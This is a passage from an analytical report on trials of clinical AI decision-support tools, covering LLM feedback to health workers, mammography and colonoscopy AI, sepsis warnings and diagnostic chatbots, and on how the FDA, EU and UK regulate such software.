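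As a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the model's feedback, health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive. About one in nine of all eligible patients would have tested positive for anaemia, so the model's feedback was directing anaemia tests to the wrong patients. The feedback did help health workers drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative.

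They also dropped one malaria test that would have been positive. The model had advised confirming a positive result before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. A study that scored only the quality of the model's advice would have counted this case as a success.

### Could health workers tell good advice from bad?

The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to sort the suggestions by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would not clearly have done either. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions in the first group and 34% of those in the second, so overall they barely filtered the advice.

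The average hides some differences, which emerge when the same counts are divided by type of suggestion:

| Suggestion about | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

Health workers filtered suggestions about drugs and advice to patients, but they still made a third of the suggested drug changes that took them further from the physician's plan. They hardly filtered suggestions about tests. The overall figures are so similar partly because many of the helpful suggestions were about history and examination, and health workers seldom acted on those.

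Some of the bad advice may have come from incomplete notes. To test this, the researchers gave the model the physician's record of the patient's symptoms and signs, along with the health worker's plan. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the plan less like the physician's. Either the physicians' notes also lacked something important or the model drew different conclusions from the same facts.

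### What reviewers can't see in a note

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic doctors to review the notes of 59 patients. By these doctors' ratings, the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 24). By the ratings of the physicians who had met the same patients, it cut the share by only 4 points (interval from a 13-point fall to a 6-point rise).

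The intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap. The researchers had also picked these patients because the physicians' ratings of their plans were unusually bad or had changed a lot. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to treat it, and the academic doctors valued this more than the physicians did. The academic doctors, who had more training, may have been right about the long-term risk, but the physicians had talked to the patients and may have known that they wouldn't take the pills or had come about something more urgent.

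More generally, note reviewers should also be expected to be generous to a language model, because both rely on the same note. Suppose a health worker doesn't notice that a child is breathing fast and writes "cough, no other findings". The model suggests a sensible plan for a simple cough, and the reviewer approves it because it fits the note. Only someone who has seen the child can tell that the plan is wrong. The reviewer's agreement with the model is therefore weak evidence that the patient got the right care.

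This casts some doubt on the gains at Penda, because reviewers in both studies judged diagnosis and treatment mainly from the notes. It may also help explain why the Kenyan panel approved of more than 90% of the advice in red alerts, while only about half of the suggestions in Kano brought the plan closer to that of a physician who had examined the patient. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a suggestion can differ from one physician's plan and still be safe.

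The Nigerian study doesn't disprove Penda's gains. It tested a different tool with less experienced management, in two clinics, outside the malaria season. Its health workers knew their plans would not affect anyone, so they may have taken less care over the feedback. The physicians rated each plan after writing their own, so they may have marked down reasonable alternatives. But researchers who rely on note review could borrow part of the design by having a second clinician examine some of the patients. Examining even a few hundred would show whether better notes go with better decisions.

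### A chatbot that interviews patients first

Language models can also influence a doctor before the visit begins. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. The report covers the patient's history and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatment. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. It randomised patients individually to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the doctor.

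Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, so they saved a little over a minute per patient. The patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so the whole process took them longer. They still rated communication with the doctor as easier (4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4), though they knew which group they were in.

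Doctors rated the PreA reports much more helpful than the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial didn't measure whether patients got healthier or whether their diagnoses were right, so a shorter visit could reflect better preparation or a doctor who stopped asking questions too soon.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were copying the PreA chatbot. They trained a program on notes from 876 visits to recognise whether the patient had used PreA. It had an F1 score of 0.57, a measure that combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of notes it labelled as PreA that really were. Since about two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients, guessing by coin toss would also score about 0.57. Tao and colleagues regard this result as compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content.

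That conclusion goes too far. Doctors read the reports on the patient's phone, which the researchers arranged specifically to prevent copying, so a lack of copied text is to be expected. A doctor can also accept a diagnosis from the chatbot and write it down in their own words. Of the 111 doctors, 72 said that PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. Suggestions they valued this much probably influenced them.

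Researchers could measure that influence with the hidden-advice design from the previous section, in which every patient would talk to the chatbot but only half the doctors would see the report.

Some evidence now comes from richer countries. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which notes drafted with a language model were of better quality than those doctors wrote alone. In the United States, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) used the Google Health app to test software that helps patients prepare for an appointment. It compared two structured versions of the software with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Every participant used AI, so the study can show which kind of preparation works better, but not whether patients are better off with AI than without it.

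## What have trials of image-reading and early-warning systems shown?

Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested it in randomised trials. The evidence for sepsis warnings and general diagnostic software is weaker, partly because clinicians know what to do next about a marked spot on a scan but often not about a risk score.

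### How MASAI sorted the mammograms

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,934 women who attended four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or the usual double reading.

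In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next:

| Score | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

For roughly the top 1% of scores, radiologists were also told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The program failed to score 0.7% of examinations, which got the usual double reading.

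Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they switched on the marks only after reading the images themselves. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, which they call a "beneficial bias". A score of 3 should make a radiologist less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a score of 10 should make them search harder. The danger is that a cancer in an examination with a low score could be missed, because only one radiologist reads the images and has a reason to expect them to be normal.

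The radiologists didn't simply obey the program. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction.

### More cancers from fewer readings

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

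The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, so it had only seven more false alarms. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. The time saved may differ from this figure, because the trial counted readings rather than minutes, and a reading with scores and marks may take longer than one without.

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. Screening harms a woman if it leads her to have surgery for one of them. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the additional cancers in the milk ducts was of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless.

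The other 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues see this as a sign that AI helps find dangerous cancers early. Their counts support this only partly. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, a type with a poorer prognosis, compared with 6 in the control group, but 33 of the 53 were grade I, the least aggressive-looking grade.

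### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This outcome is more persuasive than the detection rate because overdiagnosis can't improve it. If AI found only harmless tumours, the dangerous ones would still appear later. Interval cancers also reveal omission errors, since a cancer that a radiologist missed after seeing a low AI score may grow and cause symptoms.

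Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that margin.

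The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively, and the counts are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures combine the two kinds of cancer:

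sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, which gives:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the 6.7-point gain in sensitivity comes from the additional detection. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Each overdiagnosed cancer raises both detection and sensitivity, so both gains are open to much the same doubt.

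The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and 11 fewer afterwards, or 65 more in total. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours at the start, so some of the 65 are probably cancers that the control group also has and that later mammograms will find. Others may be overdiagnosed, and chance may explain part of the difference. Results from the next screening round would help to separate these explanations.

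The trial's results are very useful to a programme that is short of radiologists. With AI, it could cut readings by almost half, find more cancers and be reasonably confident that interval cancers would not rise much. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* goes too far in presenting the trial as the first proof that breast cancer patients do better when doctors use AI, because the difference in interval cancers could be due to chance and the published results don't include deaths.

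MASAI's results may not hold elsewhere. The trial used one AI program and one maker's mammography machines, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. In a Spanish study, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, but two radiologists still read every image. The AI programs and the way clinics used them differed between studies.

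### Colonoscopy

Colonoscopy software analyses live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor can immediately look more closely, remove the growth and send it to a laboratory. In the trial described at the start, doctors using the software found adenomas in more patients. Most other randomised trials have also found an increase, largely in small adenomas.

Removing adenomas prevents some bowel cancers, so a benefit to patients is plausible. Its size is uncertain because most small adenomas never become cancer, and a patient who has one removed may need more colonoscopies. Because cancer is a rare outcome, a trial that counted cancers would need to follow a very large number of people for years.

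### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients in the later period. One explanation is that they had come to depend on the AI and searched the bowel less carefully without it.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, with the weaknesses described earlier. Doctors may have been busier in the later period, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas. A better test would randomise doctors to several months with or without AI and then have all of them work without it.

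MASAI's published results allow a rough check in radiology, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Sánchez gives the detection rates for the first 80,033 women, and subtracting those cancers from the final totals gives approximate rates for the rest:

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | First 80,000 women | Remaining 26,000 |
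|---|---|---|
| With AI | 6.1 | About 7.2 |
| Without AI | 5.1 | About 4.5 |

Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection with AI improved because radiologists got used to the program and trusted it more. The radiologists regularly learned what further tests found in the women they recalled. The fall in detection in the group without AI is consistent with a loss of skill, but it is based on only about 58 cancers. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 5.8, so detection may not have fallen.

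If using AI made the radiologists in MASAI worse at reading without it, the control group did worse than it would have in a clinic that had never used AI, and the trial overstates the benefit. The trial understates the benefit if the AI's marks taught the radiologists what to look for, because they would then have read better in the control group too.

### Warnings of sepsis and deterioration

The best-known live studies of sepsis warnings tested TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University, and COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego. Both reported fewer deaths, but neither used random assignment. The TREWS study compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly with patients whose clinicians took longer. The COMPOSER study compared deaths before and after two emergency departments introduced the warning. Better staffing or other changes in care could produce such results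 even if the warning had no effect.

The staged introduction of a deterioration warning in 19 hospitals is better evidence, although the order in which they adopted it was not randomised. The six randomised trials described earlier were less encouraging, since only one reported fewer deaths. In the trial of 598 people with sepsis, patients received antibiotics faster, but how much they gained from this depends on how ill they were and whether they had a bacterial infection.

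### How a good prediction can fail to change care

A warning helps a patient only if several things happen in turn. The figures below are invented, for 100 patients who deteriorate:

| Step | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| The tool raises an alert | 80 |
| Staff had not already noticed the problem | 40 |
| Somebody reads the alert and acts on it | 24 |
| The action changes what happens to the patient | 6 |

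A tool with 80% sensitivity has helped six patients in 100. The benefit is often lost because the tool flags patients whom clinicians are already treating. At Michigan, for example, most of the correct Epic sepsis alerts concerned patients who had already received timely antibiotics.

Alert fatigue reduces the tool's benefit at the third step. It is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many, especially when most turn out to be wrong. A nurse who has checked seven patients and found nothing may reasonably put off checking the eighth. If staff in the example acted on 30% of the alerts instead of 60%, the tool would help three patients instead of six, but its measured accuracy would be the same.

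Improving how staff respond to alerts can therefore help more patients than improving the model. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase the number helped from six to just under seven, while getting staff to act on 80% of alerts instead of 60% would increase it to eight. At Penda Health, coaching halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, without any change to the software.

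A hospital can also raise the threshold to reduce alerts, but then the tool misses more patients. Sending alerts to someone whose job is to handle them, such as the pharmacist in the trial of 598 patients, avoids this trade-off but takes up that person's time.

Alert fatigue and automation bias can occur on the same ward. Staff may ignore the alerts they get and still feel reassured about patients who have no alerts.

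### Faster diagnoses that were no more accurate

Two studies reported in autumn 2026 tested broader tools. The first, a randomised trial called ALLIANCE, used Prof. Valmed, a language-model product that has been legal to sell for medical use in the European Union since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare diseases, using either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The results are in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

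Physicians using the AI tool Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, while those using conventional resources took 206. Their top diagnosis was correct in 33.3% and 35.0% of cases, respectively. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that accuracy was 22.2% and 23.3% before either group looked anything up. These percentages are consistent with 28 correct answers in each group at first and 42 afterwards. Conventional resources therefore helped as much as the AI did, but took more than twice as long.

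Prof. Valmed alone also put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases. Physicians who used it were exactly as accurate as the tool, as they would have been if they had copied its answers. The match doesn't prove that they did, but the researchers also found signs of substantial over-reliance in an exploratory analysis. Because the tool's first diagnosis was wrong in two-thirds of cases, even perfect use of its advice could not have helped very much.

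The physicians were also overconfident. Among those who used Prof. Valmed, average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, a larger rise than in their accuracy. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, according to the summary by Yesil Science, which nonetheless warns of "rapid, highly confident errors". Looking things up seems to have made physicians overconfident whichever resource they used.

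The right disease was among the physicians' three suggestions in 49.2% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 39.2% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but a longer list that includes the right disease might lead a doctor to order the right test. The trial couldn't measure this possible benefit because it used written cases.

### Emergency doctors who stopped opening the tool

The second study ran for four weeks in a busy emergency department, with 1,138 patients in two parallel units. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, a decision support system built from several language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations finished 9.4 minutes sooner in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance.

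Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% an hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that rate held, a doctor who opened it for half of their patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, which is plausible, but hours on shift don't measure tiredness. The department may have been more crowded later in shifts, or doctors may have been finishing work on patients whose main decisions they had already made. The fall over the four weeks could be partly due to novelty wearing off. Doctors were more likely to use SHAKED for radiology consultations, which suggests they opened it when they expected the answer to be worth the time.

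The earlier research on automation bias found that people are least likely to catch a system's errors at the end of a shift. In SHAKED, by contrast, tired doctors did not open the tool, so it could neither mislead nor help them. Software that runs in the background does not need to be opened, but it has to interrupt people, which brings back alert fatigue.

The study was an early-stage evaluation and wasn't designed to settle whether SHAKED helps patients. Two units can also differ in many ways besides the software. The researchers detected no adverse events, but with roughly half of the patients in each unit, they could easily have missed a serious harm affecting one patient in 200.

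### What the successful tasks have in common

| Tool | Question | How a clinician can check | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (MASAI) | Could this image show cancer? | Look at the marked area | Second reading or recall |
| Colonoscopy software | Is this a polyp? | Look more closely | Remove it and test it |
| Sepsis and deterioration warnings | Is this patient about to get worse? | Examine the patient and order tests | Depends on the hospital |
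| Prof. Valmed | Which disease is this? | Read about each disease and order tests | The doctor decides |
| SHAKED | Various | Depends on the question | The doctor decides |

The first two tools have the best evidence. Each has a narrow task, and clinicians can check its output in seconds and know what to do about a positive result. A biopsy or laboratory test then shows whether the tool was right, so false positives rarely lead to treatment. Missed findings get no such check, so in MASAI they could be assessed only after interval cancers had been diagnosed.

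Sepsis warnings suggest that a narrow question isn't enough. The question is as specific as the one in breast screening, but the nurse can't confirm the answer by looking at a marked spot, and the right response may be antibiotics, fluids or just another blood test. Prof. Valmed's question is much wider, and a doctor who spends 94 seconds on a rare disease can hardly check the tool's answer.

Five tools are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. The same features also make a tool easier to test. Researchers can randomise mammograms one at a time and count cancers, while a chat tool that slightly improved hundreds of different decisions would need a much more complicated trial. Some of the gap in evidence may therefore be due to differences in how easy the tools are to test.

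A hospital can't make sepsis as easy to see as a polyp, but before it launches a warning system it can decide who goes to the patient after an alert, how soon, and which tests that person orders. A trial would then test the warning and the response together, so a hospital that bought only the software could not expect the same result.

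## What do regulators require, and what is left to hospitals?

Hospitals cannot assume that a regulator has checked whether decision-support software works. In the United States, the FDA reviews some of these products before they go on sale, but it rarely sees evidence of their effect on patients' health. Many others reach clinicians without review because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted them from the rules for medical devices.

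### Which software is exempt in the United States

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. It is guidance, so it isn't legally binding. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria, which depend on what the developer intends it to do:

- Inputs: it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
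- Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints facts about the patient, or general material such as guidelines.
- Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Independent review: it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Two hypothetical products show how the criteria work. A guideline matcher reads the test results and drug list of an adult with pneumonia, lists the treatments that a current guideline supports, and shows which facts it used. A sepsis predictor continuously reads heart rate and oxygen levels from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when it predicts sepsis within hours.

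| Criterion | Guideline matcher | Sepsis predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Meets it, because it uses single results and written notes | Fails, because continuous readings form a pattern |
| Medical information | Meets it | Fails, because the FDA doesn't count such patterns as medical information |
| Recommendations | Meets it by offering options | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
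| Independent review | Meets it if clinicians can see the guideline, the match and any missing facts | Fails, because staff have too little time to review the basis |

The matcher is exempt from regulation as a device, but the predictor is not. The predictor would still be a device if its developer replaced the monitor feed with ordinary entries from the patient's record. In the examples transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and alerts a clinician is a device.

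The matcher could also lose its exemption if its developer disclosed too little. One of the FDA's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It uses only the written record and isn't for urgent decisions, but it counts as a device because clinicians can't see which facts it used, which variables mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on separate data.

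### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. It reissued the new version on 29 January, after deleting leftover mentions of urgent decisions from its discussion of the recommendations criterion. The 2022 text survives in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, so readers can compare the two directly:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
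| A single specific recommendation | Fails the recommendations criterion | Still fails, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the recommendations criterion | The FDA deleted this statement and says it won't enforce the rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendations and independent-review criteria | The rule is now under independent review, though some examples still cite both |
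| Automation bias | Discussed under recommendations | Discussed under independent review |
| Explaining the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

Two law firms seem to disagree about how the FDA changed its treatment of automation bias. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) says that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, which lets more software avoid device status. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says that the FDA still highlights the bias.

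The FDA removed the discussion of automation bias from the recommendations criterion but moved most of it to the independent-review criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. In the new text, the FDA still defines automation bias, describes commission and omission errors, and says that urgency increases the bias. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so moving a requirement from one criterion to another does not exempt any software. Tools for urgent decisions are therefore still devices, contrary to what Sheppard Mullin says.

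The FDA has since deleted its 2022 statement that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list. The deletion fits the actual change in policy, which now allows some tools to give one answer or a risk score without FDA review.

Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails a criterion for "non-device" status, although Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes it as potentially "non-device". The FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules for this software. Gonzalez and Newberger note that this has the same effect for developers today as an exemption, but that the FDA could start enforcing the rules later.

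The FDA also leaves the meaning of "urgent" vague. Its examples allow a score for a patient's future risk of heart trouble and an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not a score for the risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours. A developer whose tool predicts an event in the next week has to guess whether the FDA would allow it.

### The case for and against the looser reading

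Critics argued that the old rule could make software worse by forcing developers to invent choices even when guidelines pointed to one best treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* objected to the 2022 version because the law's recommendations criterion doesn't mention lists, risk scores or urgency.

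There is little evidence that lists protect clinicians. In the experiment on explanation formats described earlier, lists of diagnoses misled radiologists. But the experiment didn't compare a list with a single bare answer, so it doesn't refute the FDA's old claim.

Cooley also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The FDA could have cited much better evidence from medicine, including several of the experiments in this report. There is weaker evidence for the FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias. In Rosbach's study, pathologists under time pressure did not abandon correct judgements more often, although their errors were larger when they did. But there is still a reason to regulate tools used for urgent decisions, because a nurse with two minutes to act can't check much, even if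 she is no more inclined than usual to trust the software.

The main argument against the looser reading is that clinicians might use a tool that nobody outside the company has tested. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if developers haven't validated them properly. Epic's first sepsis model showed how far a company's own figures can differ from the results of an outside test. Software that gives urgent warnings, as that model did, is still a device under the guidance, but a company's figures for a 90-day risk score could be wrong in the same way.

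The exception for single recommendations also requires someone to decide that only one option is appropriate. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide this. A tool that has missed a drug allergy may identify only one antibiotic as suitable because of that error.

Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, expects generative AI to be used more widely and to increase automation bias and loss of skill. He also notes that the tools the FDA won't regulate include some that recommend antibiotics or intravenous fluids, which hospital patients can need urgently.

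In both versions, the independent-review criterion has the same weakness: it covers whether clinicians can check the advice, but not whether they do. Physicians in the CORA study had to judge the sources and still often gave up correct answers. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but it doesn't ask developers to measure how well users resist wrong advice.

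Allowing single recommendations is fairly well justified, since a fake second option helps nobody. Leaving risk scores unreviewed is harder to justify, because a clinician can read exactly how a score works and still not know whether it is accurate at their hospital.

### What clearance proves

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already legally on sale. For image-reading software, a test on stored scans is often enough. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices go through a review called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

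*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (John Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Only 53 of the summaries (7.7%) reported a prospective study, and three reported patient outcomes. Nearly half didn't state the study design, so the true share of devices with prospective data may be higher. Lunde's later, wider search also found patient outcomes for only three devices.

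Clearance is therefore reasonable evidence that a device does its stated task about as well as an older product. It usually doesn't show how clinicians respond to the device's errors. If no trial tested the older product with patients, equivalence to it can't show that the new device benefits them either.

### Chat tools that clinicians use

A general chatbot can avoid device regulation even if thousands of doctors ask it about treatment, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. AGG's lawyers stress that the FDA looks at labels and marketing to judge intended use. A chatbot sold for general use without medical claims is not ordinarily a medical device.

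A chat tool sold to clinicians has to meet the four criteria or go through FDA review, but the guidance doesn't explain how such a tool could meet them. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address AI in general or chatbots for clinicians in particular, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI.

The criteria are awkward to apply because users can ask a chat tool anything. If a doctor asks about long-term treatment for high blood pressure, the answer could plausibly be exempt. If she then asks what to do about a patient who is collapsing, the same software is supporting an urgent decision. The developer can state that the tool isn't for emergencies, but users can still ask about them.

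The consultation at the start of this report also included a question about antibiotics. The FDA says it won't enforce the device rules for software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But it recommends that the software's inputs include all important information and that the software identify anything missing. A chat tool that suggests clarithromycin without asking what other drugs the patient takes probably wouldn't meet those recommendations.

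The rule is stricter for software that advises patients, which the FDA regards as a device, but enforcement is less clear. Ranji describes a Utah pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic can renew prescriptions for people with chronic diseases, and as of January 2026 the FDA had not tried to regulate it.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests how it might evaluate generative AI that does count as a device. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would judge risk by how much the software does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Evaluation would resemble the training and licensing of clinicians. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication. The company would then confirm the device's performance under realistic conditions,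 using anything from old patient records or a silent trial to a randomised trial.

The usefulness of the benchmark stage depends on the quality of the benchmarks, and exam scores were a poor guide to safety in the NOHARM study. The second stage could make up for weak benchmarks, but a company that used only old records there would still have no evidence about how clinicians use the advice.

Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could get useful tools to patients sooner, but patients would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated, and somebody would have to do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible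 for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The provider groups have a good argument about the underlying model, which a hospital usually can't inspect. But a developer can't know how a tool will perform in every hospital. Epic's newer sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals, which could be discovered only by using local data.

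### The European Union

European law does not have the American exemption for software that shows its reasons. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, one step above the lowest-risk class. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence.

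The hypothetical guideline matcher would therefore be exempt in the United States but need outside assessment in the EU. Even a drug-interaction warning, which the FDA lists as exempt, can count as a medical device in the EU. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses.

A device can pass a notified body's assessment without a trial in patients. Manufacturers have to provide clinical evidence suited to the device and its risks, but this evidence can include published studies and tests of accuracy. Prof. Valmed could already be sold for medical use in the EU when the ALLIANCE trial found that it made physicians faster but no more accurate.

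The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on the system's output.

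Awareness is a weak requirement, since training did not protect the physicians in Qazi's first trial from planted errors. A developer could satisfy a narrow reading of the article with a warning in the manual. Testing clinicians with deliberately wrong advice would show whether they can override the system in practice, but the Act doesn't specify such a test.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The device rules apply in the meantime. Once the AI Act's duties begin, hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how the systems work, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

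### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Britain still uses rules based on older EU law. These rules place some decision-support software in the lowest-risk class, so its maker can declare that it complies without outside assessment. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. In September 2025, it announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how to handle problems such as AI errors and changes in performance.

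Stricter rules for monitoring medical devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers have to collect information on how their devices perform in use and report serious incidents. This helps with faults that somebody notices, but a clinician who accepts a plausible wrong answer may never know there is anything to report.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what is worth paying for, publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health tools. Meeting the framework isn't a legal requirement for sale, so a tool can be sold legally in Britain and still fall well short of what NICE recommends. Tools that guide diagnosis or treatment belong to the framework's highest tier, for which NICE wants a good study comparing the tool with existing care, evidence that the benefits occur in practice, and an agreed plan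 to track performance over time.

### What hospitals have to check before launch

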